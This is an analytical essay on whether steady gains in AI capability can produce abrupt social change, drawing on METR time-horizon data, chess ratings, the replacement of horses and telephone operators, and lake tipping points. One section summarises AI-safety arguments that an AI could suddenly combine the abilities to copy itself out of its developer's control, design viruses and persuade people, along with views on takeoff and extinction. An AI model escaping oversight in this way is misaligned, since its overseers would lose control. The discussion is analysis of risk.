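# Can smooth gains in AI capability cause abrupt breakdowns in society and institutions?

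## What smooth and abrupt mean, and why one can follow from the other

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at a fairly regular pace for several years, at least on the tests that researchers use to track them. Courts, banks, employers and other institutions may or may not change as steadily. In many historical cases, a gradual cause had a sudden effect, and writers who worry about AI often cite them. Their critics answer that new technologies usually take decades to spread, which leaves time to adjust. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use "smooth" and "sudden" to describe different things.

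### Three curves

A *capability curve* plots a measure of what AI systems can do, such as their score on a set of test problems, over time. A *task-success curve* plots how often a system succeeds at something people care about, such as finishing a day's programming work unaided or beating a grandmaster at chess. An *outcome curve* plots what happens in society, such as how many programmers have jobs or how long a court takes to hear a case. People who call AI progress smooth usually mean the capability curve, while people who fear shocks are thinking of the outcome curve, which need not have the same shape.

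*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological trends, gives a usable definition of a jump in a capability curve. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most mental work.) A technological discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have brought the same gain. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. AI Impacts found that discontinuities of more than ten years are rare, with about five verified examples across all of technology.

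Outcomes need a different measure, because institutions such as courts and banks need time to react. An *abrupt change* is a change in outcome that comes faster than the affected institution can respond, so the same speed can be abrupt for a legislature but not for a trading firm. The term *breakdown* is narrower and applies only when an institution stops performing its function, rather than performing it worse or reorganising. The *driver* is the slowly changing cause, such as engine quality, interest rates or AI capability. A *threshold* is a level of the driver at which a further unit of change in the driver changes the outcome much more than earlier units did.

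### How regular the capability record is

The most cited record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

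*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of the best models of March 2025 at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in twenty months.

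The trend is regular enough for rough forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor reached five. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, although the new task set makes the comparison loose.

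How smooth the curve looks depends on the scale. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same space, the horizon rises in a nearly straight line. On an ordinary axis, the step from five hours to twelve is larger than all earlier progress combined. Neither axis is more correct than the other. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

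The line also bends. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in that index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* sped up, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) splits Epoch's index by company and finds one bend in each line. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each line is nearly straight before and after its bend.

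A much sharper bend appeared in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, the company's 2022 model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses them to calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, nine months bring as much progress as five years did before. The 2007 chess discontinuity was also equal to five years of earlier progress, but it came in one advance, while this gain came over months and several models.

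The cause is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane one: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the bend is mostly catching up and may not last. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers have been trying to explain why the loss data break their trend while two broad capability indexes do not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

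Loss also leaves out a large part of how developers now improve their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A change between models can therefore show up in one measure and not in another.

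The gap between tests and real work is even larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. Naam also found that the gap is growing. That matters more than its current size, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, a steady factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. Models are also weak at judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

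So recorded AI capability has risen quickly and fairly regularly, with some changes in pace. Capability can rise without any jump and still rise too fast for the people who have to respond to it.

### Small gains in reliability

Multiplying probabilities is the simplest way to get a sharp task-success curve from a smooth capability curve. Suppose a job has 100 steps, one unrepaired mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finishing the job is then *p* to the power of 100.

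| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length of job finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 23 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising a tool's success rate on single steps from 97% to 99.5% may look minor, but it can turn a tool that nearly always fails at whole, many-step jobs into one that succeeds more often than not.

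The right-hand column is a time horizon counted in steps, and it roughly doubles whenever the error rate halves. Raising the success rate per step from 97% to 99.5% multiplies the horizon by six, or about 2.6 doublings. By a rough estimate, that takes a little over nine months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or a year and a half at the older pace of one every seven months. Real models have already improved this much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of about five hours. Under the formula, the older model has a 5% chance of completing a task of three hours and forty minutes, and the newer one has a chance of about 60%.

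This is a toy model, and METR's data don't fit it exactly. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent errors at a constant rate would not produce that pattern. Some tasks contain a step that the AI cannot do, and agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. The average success rate across many tasks is therefore likely to rise more gradually than the table suggests, though an AI may go abruptly from always failing a particular task to always succeeding at it.

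The reliability a user needs also matters. In the same toy model, a system that completes 27-hour tasks half the time completes 99% of tasks only if they last 23 minutes or less. At the recent pace, it would take another 22 months to reach 99% on 27-hour tasks. A programmer who checks every result may therefore start relying on such a system nearly two years before a hospital or a bank can, even though all of them would be responding sensibly to the same curve.

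In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models had "emergent abilities", skills such as multi-digit arithmetic that were absent in small models and appeared, seemingly without warning, in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the effect came from the scoring. Scores jump when only a fully correct sum counts, but rise steadily when each correct digit earns credit. The reply was a strong argument about what happens inside the models, but it is less decisive for people who use the output, because a single wrong digit still makes an invoice wrong.

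### Chess, and a claim that needs correcting

Chess has an explicit formula linking strength to results. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 382 gives 90%. A steady climb in rating therefore produces an S-shaped curve in results: flat while the machine is hopelessly weak, steep around equality, and flat again once it is far ahead.

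Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in an essay on AI that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. Jones says that a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

These numbers are inconsistent. A program has to gain about 763 points to go from 382 points behind to 382 points ahead, which takes a little over 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate would have cut the grandmaster's expected score from 90% to about 34%, not to 10%. The starting point is doubtful too, since the world champion Garry Kasparov had already lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, though Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer.

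Jones's ten years can be reconciled with the roughly fifteen given by the formula only if progress was uneven. AI Impacts' chess discontinuity, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress, falls in 2007, within Jones's decade, and adding it to ten years of ordinary progress gives roughly fifteen. But the example was meant to show the effect of steady progress. It still supports a weaker but useful claim, that a constant rate of improvement took computers from usually losing to usually winning within a grandmaster's career, with most of the change in results in the middle of that period.

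In both the chess and reliability examples, the time a change takes is the width of the steep part of the curve divided by the speed of the driver. For chess, that is 763 points at 50 points a year, or about fifteen years. For the 100-step job, it is 2.6 doublings at 3.6 months each, or about nine months. Whether a change is abrupt depends on how this time compares with the time the affected people need to respond, so an S-shaped curve alone isn't enough to tell.

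### Whether danger could arrive suddenly

Some writers on AI safety apply this reasoning to dangerous capabilities. They are responding to people who find AI's gradual improvement reassuring and expect plenty of warning. They argue that a system's intelligence may rise a little every month while the system goes from sometimes outwitting people to nearly always outwitting them over a short period. Their precedent is coding agents, which they say went from somewhat useful to able to do much of a programmer's work between February and November 2025, without a new paradigm.

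The next step in the argument is a list of abilities that would be dangerous together in an AI: copying itself out of its developer's control, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. None requires performance far beyond that of the best humans, and all seem to improve with general capability. They might therefore arrive close together, and the dangerous combination would be complete when the last one arrived.

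Its proponents concede that the abilities might arrive at different times or in different models, which would let researchers study each one before the combination became dangerous. They doubt that this would help much. Some dangerous abilities may go untracked. A system that is good at AI research could fix its own weaknesses in other areas. And if one ability lags for years, the others will be more developed by the time it arrives.

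The argument succeeds against the claim that gradual progress *guarantees* warning, but it doesn't predict how long the crossing would take. Estimating that would mean dividing the width of the steep part of the curve for "can outwit humanity" by the speed of progress, and nobody knows that width. The chess analogy also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because human players stayed at roughly the same level while the programs improved, whereas people defending against a dangerous system would have other AI systems to help them. AI Impacts adds that human skill varies a great deal between people and between tasks, so overtaking "humans" is a long series of crossings. Even so, a crossing could take only months if the driver keeps its present speed, and few regulators act that quickly.

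AI Impacts also raises an economic objection to thresholds of this kind. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would foresee this and spend heavily to reach that speed, until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed might then jump without a similar jump in value for money. The measures that people care about should therefore be smoother than the technical ones. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well supported it is. The argument also covers only gains that somebody can foresee and pay for. A court that receives ten times as many filings did not weigh the price of the new technology as a customer would, and no investor profits from spreading the court's extra work over a longer period.

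Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, also think that capability itself may jump. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium can raise the number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce from just under one to just over one. The individual reactions stay the same, but below one the chain reaction dies out and above one it keeps growing. As evidence that intelligence works similarly, they cite the human brain, which they describe as a slightly upgraded chimpanzee brain, three or four times larger. AI might cross such a threshold when it gains long-term memory, or when AI systems start to build better AI systems. They say that nobody knows where the threshold lies, and that their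 conclusion about extinction does not depend on a fast takeoff.

AI Impacts doubts the evolutionary evidence. It argues that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now do well, so evolutionary history tells us little about what happens when engineers aim at those things directly. Humans may also owe their success more to shared language and accumulated inventions than to individual brains. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely run far enough to dominate everything else. The capability record so far shows changes of slope, which cannot settle the dispute because a reaction just below the critical point also looks unremarkable.

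### Slower views, and four questions

Two other positions expect no sudden break. One is the slow-diffusion view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that the pace of AI's effects depends mainly on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through its possible users over time. Because people and organisations change their habits slowly, they expect institutions to be able to keep up with the effects even if capability rises steeply.

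Proponents of the gradual-erosion view, which they call gradual disempowerment, also think a dramatic break need not happen, but they are more pessimistic about the outcome. As AI takes over more of the work that once made institutions depend on people, humans could lose influence through many small steps, each reasonable at the time.

Examples can be found for every one of these positions, which is why single examples persuade so few people. Putting the same four questions to each case makes the cases comparable:

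1. Was the driver smooth? As the chess example shows, a trend that people remember as steady may contain a jump.
2. Was the outcome abrupt, measured against the time the affected institution needed to respond?
3. By what mechanism did the change happen? It may be a plain threshold, as in the 100-step job. It may be a *cascade*, in which each person's or firm's action makes the next one's more likely, or *contagion*, in which losses spread from one institution to others linked to it. It may be *overload*, in which work arrives faster than an institution can process it and a backlog grows. Or it may be a *critical transition*, a jump between two self-sustaining states, which can be hard to undo.
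4. Did the institution break, get worse at its job, or adapt?

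## Horses and telephone operators: how fast machines replaced them

Andy Jones's essay, the source of the chess example, also discusses horses. Steam engines date from about 1700, and according to Jones they improved steadily for 200 years. For the first 120 years they made no difference to horses, but between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones concludes that steady progress led to sudden equivalence, the point at which the machine could do the animal's work. In a modern parallel, AI took over, within six months, 80% of the questions that new colleagues at Anthropic used to bring to Jones.

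### Counting the horses

The official counts are in *Horses and Mules*, a table from the US Bureau of the Census's 1959 census of agriculture.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change in number | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.1 million | | |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | +1.2 million | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −6.3 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −5.0 million | −26% |
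| 1950 | 7.6 million | −6.3 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −4.7 million | −61% |

The number of draft animals on farms fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, and took four decades, from 1920 to 1959, to fall by nearly 90%. The percentage lost each decade grew mainly because fewer animals remained. Farms lost roughly five or six million animals every ten years, so the decline was close to a straight line.

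The table counts mules together with horses, but counting horses alone would not make Jones's figure correct. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), an economic history of the American farm tractor, reports that 52% of farms had horses in 1935 and 39% still had them in 1950. Jones's description is much closer to the truth for the smaller group of horses and mules kept outside farms, mostly in cities and mines. The same study reports that their number fell 89%, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

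Horse numbers grew through most of the age of steam before they collapsed. American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and almost six times as many in 1920. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes an earlier, similar case on English canals, where a horse could pull 50 times as much as it could on a road. Some observers expected canals to make many horses unnecessary, but trade grew so much that total demand for horses held steady or rose. A new technology can raise demand for the old source of power for a long time, until another technology can do all of its work.

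### Why similar users switch together

In the simplest model of replacement, a *substitution threshold*, each user switches when the machine becomes cheaper for that user. Suppose a year's work by machine costs $200 at first, and the price falls by $5 each year. In two farming districts, the same work by horse costs an average of $100. The farmers in one district are much alike, and their costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2, so about two-thirds of them pay between $98 and $102. The other district has hills, small plots and large estates, and its costs have a standard deviation of $20.

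| Year | Cost by machine | Switched, similar farmers | Switched, varied farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 | 0% | 1% |
| 15 | $125 | 0% | 11% |
| 19 | $105 | 1% | 40% |
| 20 | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 | $95 | 99% | 60% |
| 25 | $75 | 100% | 89% |
| 30 | $50 | 100% | 99% |

Nearly all the similar farmers switch within two years, while the varied farmers take about ten years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, although the machine is the same and improves at the same speed. In general, the time from 10% to 90% is about 2.6 times the standard deviation divided by the yearly fall in cost, which is a spread divided by a speed, as with chess ratings.

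The farmers in this example don't copy each other. If users do influence each other, as they can on a website that depends on its visitors, even users who differ from one another may leave at about the same time.

### What set the pace of the tractor

Farmers faced several thresholds, because tractors became useful for different tasks at different times. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough and harrow, but they were useless for weeding between rows of growing crops. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and the Farmall of 1924 was the first that could work among row crops. Rubber tyres, which arrived on new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. A farmer might therefore replace horses for ploughing years before replacing them for other work. In 1940, 23% of farms had a tractor, but fewer than 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

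Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* centres on the difference between a technology's spread within one use and its spread to new uses. Tractors spread quickly in the narrow uses that suited them, but spread to other crops and tasks only after more general designs appeared. Improvements to the tractor could spread very fast. Six years after rubber tyres appeared, 95% of new American tractors had them.

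The numerical example leaves out that horses also became cheaper. As farmers bought tractors, they needed fewer horses and less hay. The real price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level, so it was still reasonable for farmers who had not yet switched to keep their horses. Olmstead and Rhode find this effect even in places with almost no tractors. In the East South Central states, from Kentucky to Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already halved since 1920. Caterpillar tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South to reduce the supply in California.

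Breeders reacted much faster than farmers. Their decision depended on the price of a grown horse compared with the cost of raising a colt, a ratio that Olmstead and Rhode liken to a measure economists use for investment in factories. When the ratio fell permanently by 10%, the number of colts per adult animal fell by about 7% to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) typically fell by more than two-thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s. By then, about 7% of American farms had a tractor, but animals made up only 15% to 30% of new pulling power on farms.

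Investment in horses fell off within about a decade, but the stock of animals took forty years to run down because horses live a long time and few farmers sent theirs to slaughter. The average age of the animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half in 1935. The number of foals would therefore have been a much better guide to what was happening than the total number of horses.

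Economists disagree about why tractors did not spread faster. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue that no barriers held farmers back. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little afterwards, yet adoption sped up only after 1940. They attribute the delay to low wages, which favoured horses because horses needed more labour than tractors. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Their model assumes perfect rental markets and profit-maximising farmers. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, it roughly reproduces the number of tractors in each period and the S-curve of adoption.

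Olmstead and Rhode give wages a smaller role. They estimate that the fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to wages accounts for about 22% of the rise in the log odds of owning a tractor. They attribute most of the rest to general effects of time, including better designs and the spread of information. But their cost estimates are imprecise, so wages could have played a larger role. Both explanations are a problem for Jones's account, in which engine quality is the only driver. If Manuelli and Seshadri are right, the fastest phase of replacement came when human labour became expensive, long after the steepest improvement in tractors' value for money.

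Their model has one representative farm, with no variety among farmers, yet it still produces a slow S-curve because costs changed slowly and the farm could mix horses with tractors. So a slow curve doesn't prove that users have different thresholds. Olmstead and Rhode add that farmers could change their own thresholds. Many bought or rented more land after getting a tractor, and in the early years 40% or more of tractors did some paid work on other people's farms.

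The transition was long, but it still changed farming greatly. A conservative estimate is that by 1960 tractors had removed the need for 1.7 million workers, equal to 24% of those still employed on farms, and that there were about a million fewer farms than there would have been without tractors.

### Telephone exchanges that changed in minutes

A farm could keep a few horses beside its tractor for twenty years, but a telephone exchange usually could not keep its old switchboard in the same way because every customer's line ran through it.

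In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. Mechanical switching let callers dial the number themselves. In the final step of the change, called a cutover, workers cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the new machines. This took only a few minutes and left most local operators with no work. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, expected to need up to 80% fewer operators in large cities, keeping some for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

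Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these cutovers to study what automation does to workers. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. (AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.) Feigenbaum and Gross collected cutover dates from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people, where the company usually converted everyone at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. They then compared census records from 1910 to 1940 in cities before and after a cutover, with the remaining cities as a control group, and allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

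When a town switched to dial service, the number of young women working there as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50% to 80%. The timing of the switch varied greatly, even between similar towns. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

Nationally, the change was slow. The share of telephones with dial service in the Bell System, AT&T's network of regional companies, was 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and it did not reach 100% until 1978. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose by 35% during the 1920s, from 135,000 to 182,000, because telephone use was growing so quickly. The national totals for 1920 and 1930 alone would therefore have suggested that dial service did not threaten operators' jobs. By 1940, the number of operators had fallen to 153,000.

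The arithmetic is the same as in the farming example, with cities in place of farmers. Each city contributes an almost vertical step, but several hundred steps spread over sixty years add up to a gentle slope, so a change can look gradual in the national statistics even when it is abrupt for everyone who lives through it.

### Who lost and who adapted

Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 operators to their census records ten years later to find out what happened to them. Women often changed their surnames at marriage, so the researchers made the links using family trees that amateur genealogists had built online. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, and also compared operators in cities that switched with those in cities that did not.

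Telephone operators whose city had switched to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators a decade later, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women who still worked, those from cities that had switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These averages are modest partly because up to 40% of operators quit in a year, so many would have left anyway. The losses fell mainly on the minority who had made the job a career.

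A 1933 Women's Bureau report describes what happened to 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, though many had spent time unemployed and taken lower wages. The other 27 were in neither group.

Younger women, who reached working age after the cutover, did much better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely moved. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become available, since most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries.

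This is encouraging but not conclusive. The estimated change in overall employment is 0.03 points with a standard error of 0.43, so a real fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely but possible. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Waitresses also earned less than operators, so the employment rate can stay stable while the jobs people hold get worse.

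The cutovers were more abrupt for some than for others, if abrupt means too fast to respond to. The company had prepared each exchange for two or three years, and local labour markets absorbed the job losses. A 35-year-old operator with fifteen years at the switchboard had far less room to adjust, even if she had read about the new dials in the newspaper. The workforce aged much as the horse population had, with young women falling from about 69% of operators in 1920 to 28% in 1940.

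### Why AT&T waited

Inventors had refined automatic switching by the early 1890s. AT&T began experimenting with it in 1902, but its engineers did not recommend it for large cities until 1917. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) gives two main reasons for the delay.

One was the size of the market. A network of *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 telephones has about half a million and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. Manual switching thus became disproportionately difficult as a network grew, and machines paid off in large cities first. As the technology improved, it became profitable in smaller places, and they switched too. Population explains far more about which cities had switched by 1940 than any other characteristic the two economists tested, including wages and union activity.

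Operators' work was also hard to automate, although connecting a call looks like a narrow task, because nearly every other activity at AT&T depended on it in some way. A cutover to mechanical switching required new telephone sets, new numbers, new directories and often a regulator's approval. The company had to adapt both its organisation and the machines before they worked well together.

The programme then slowed further as investment fell in the Depression and wartime limits on copper almost stopped new installations. The regional companies also made their own decisions about each exchange, which helps explain why Lowell waited more than fourteen years longer than Lawrence.

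### First use and heavy use

Replacing horses took forty years and the switch to dial telephones took sixty, both at the slow end of the historical range. Economists often measure how long a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 21 innovations that averaged 15 years and another of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took 4 to 12. In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn instead measured the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. This delay averaged 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

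Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, reached its first users much faster. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and found that about 39% used generative AI. It had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did at first. But only about one worker in nine used it every workday, and the researchers estimated that it assisted with at most a few percent of all working hours. These figures are over two years old and will have risen since, but the gap between how many people use generative AI and how much they use it still matters, because having tried a tool is a weak sign of depending on it.

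A single adoption figure can understate or overstate how far a machine has replaced what came before it. In 1940, 23% of American farms owned a tractor, but tractors supplied 65% of all the pulling power on farms, because large farms had bought first and each tractor replaced several horses. Most farms with a tractor still kept draft animals. With AI, a modest share of firms could likewise account for most of the work it does.

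Some of the obstacles that slowed the spread of tractors and dial telephones are smaller for AI. A firm can subscribe to an AI service without waiting for its old equipment to wear out, and a better model can reach every subscriber on the day of its release. If the users are also similar, such as thousands of call centres handling the same kinds of request, switching becomes worthwhile for them at about the same time, and they may switch within months of each other. But AT&T's main difficulty was fitting a machine into work that many other people depended on, and faster software delivery doesn't remove that difficulty. The telephone record gives a reason to look for any job losses from AI in particular firms and age groups first, since a call centre could replace most of its staff over a weekend without visibly changing the national unemployment rate.

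## Lakes that turn turbid, and whether societies tip in the same way

In the simple model of horses and tractors, a farmer switches to a machine when its work costs less than $100 a year, and would switch back if the cost rose above $100 again. A critical transition, or tipping point, is much harder to undo, because the new state sustains itself just as the old one did. The standard example is a shallow lake that stays clear for years while phosphorus washes into it, then turns murky with algae. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, count such lakes among the best-documented candidates for ecosystems with two stable states. Researchers have since applied the theory to societies, where there is much less evidence for it.

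### How a lake flips

Phosphorus feeds algae. The usual model goes back to Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, and follows the concentration of phosphorus in the water, *x*:

dx/dt = a − bx + r x^p / (x^p + h^p)

The left side is the speed at which *x* changes. On the right, *a* is the driver, the phosphorus flowing in from farms and sewage. The term *bx* is the loss, which *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) attributes to phosphorus settling on the bottom, flowing out or ending up in bottom-dwelling plants. The last term is recycling, mainly phosphorus that the mud releases back into the water. Recycling cannot exceed *r* and reaches half of *r* when *x* equals *h*, while *p* sets how sharply it switches on around that level.

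Recycling creates a *positive feedback*, because more phosphorus in the water causes the mud to release still more. Real lakes also have a feedback through plants. Underwater plants keep the water clear by holding down the sediment and suppressing algae, while murky water deprives the plants of light.

The lake is in balance when input plus recycling equals loss. With *b*, *r* and *h* set to 1 and *p* set to 8, this happens at three levels of phosphorus for some inputs.

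| Input *a* | Clear state | Dividing level | Turbid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 0.70 | none | none | 1.68 |

A lake below the dividing level returns to the clear state, and a lake above it moves to the turbid one. Two otherwise identical lakes with an input of 0.50 can therefore stay in different states indefinitely because their histories differ.

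Suppose input rises slowly from 0.30. Phosphorus in the clear lake also rises slowly until input passes about 0.66. At that point the clear state and the dividing level meet and disappear, and phosphorus climbs from 0.77 to about 1.64 although input has barely changed. The lake stays turbid even if input is cut back to 0.40, and clears only when input falls below about 0.39. This gap between the two thresholds is called *hysteresis*, and it means the driver must fall well below the original threshold before the old state returns.

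The table also shows how a lake can become fragile while still looking healthy. At an input of 0.50, a storm would have to add about 0.50 to the phosphorus level to push a clear lake over the dividing level, but at an input of 0.65, adding 0.11 is enough.

Slower pollution delays a lake's jump to a turbid state, but once the jump begins, the lake's own feedback largely determines how fast and how large it is. This differs from chess ratings and tractors, where the change took twice as long when its underlying cause moved half as fast.

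However, a feedback alone does not guarantee a jump. With *p* = 2 and everything else unchanged, the mud still releases more phosphorus as the level in the water rises, but each input has only one balanced level, so the lake changes smoothly in both directions. With *p* back at 8 and *b* below about 0.69, a turbid lake stays turbid even if input falls to zero.

Meyers, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, reports that a new treatment plant cut external phosphorus to Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80% in 1973. The lake's oxygen had not recovered by 1981 because the sediments were still releasing phosphorus. This fits hysteresis, but it also fits a very slow recovery, and eight years of data may not be enough to distinguish them.

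### Slow recovery as a warning

As a lake approaches the upper threshold, the forces pulling it back to the clear state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This effect, called *critical slowing down*, can be measured. New disturbances arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so the effects add up and the fluctuations grow, which raises the *variance*. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the *autocorrelation*.

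The model gives exact values for small random shocks. One unit of time is roughly how long the lake would take to lose 63% of its phosphorus if none were added or recycled.

| Input *a* | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation, one time unit apart | Variance, relative to input 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 0.65 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
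| 0.659 | 5.9 | 0.89 | 8.5 |

The warning comes late. When input reaches 0.60, about five-sixths of the way from 0.30 to the threshold, variance is only 40% above its starting value. If input rose by 0.01 a year, most of the increase in variance would come in the last six years before the threshold. Measuring that increase would also require data spanning several recovery times, which get longer as the lake nears the threshold.

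### Adding bass to a lake

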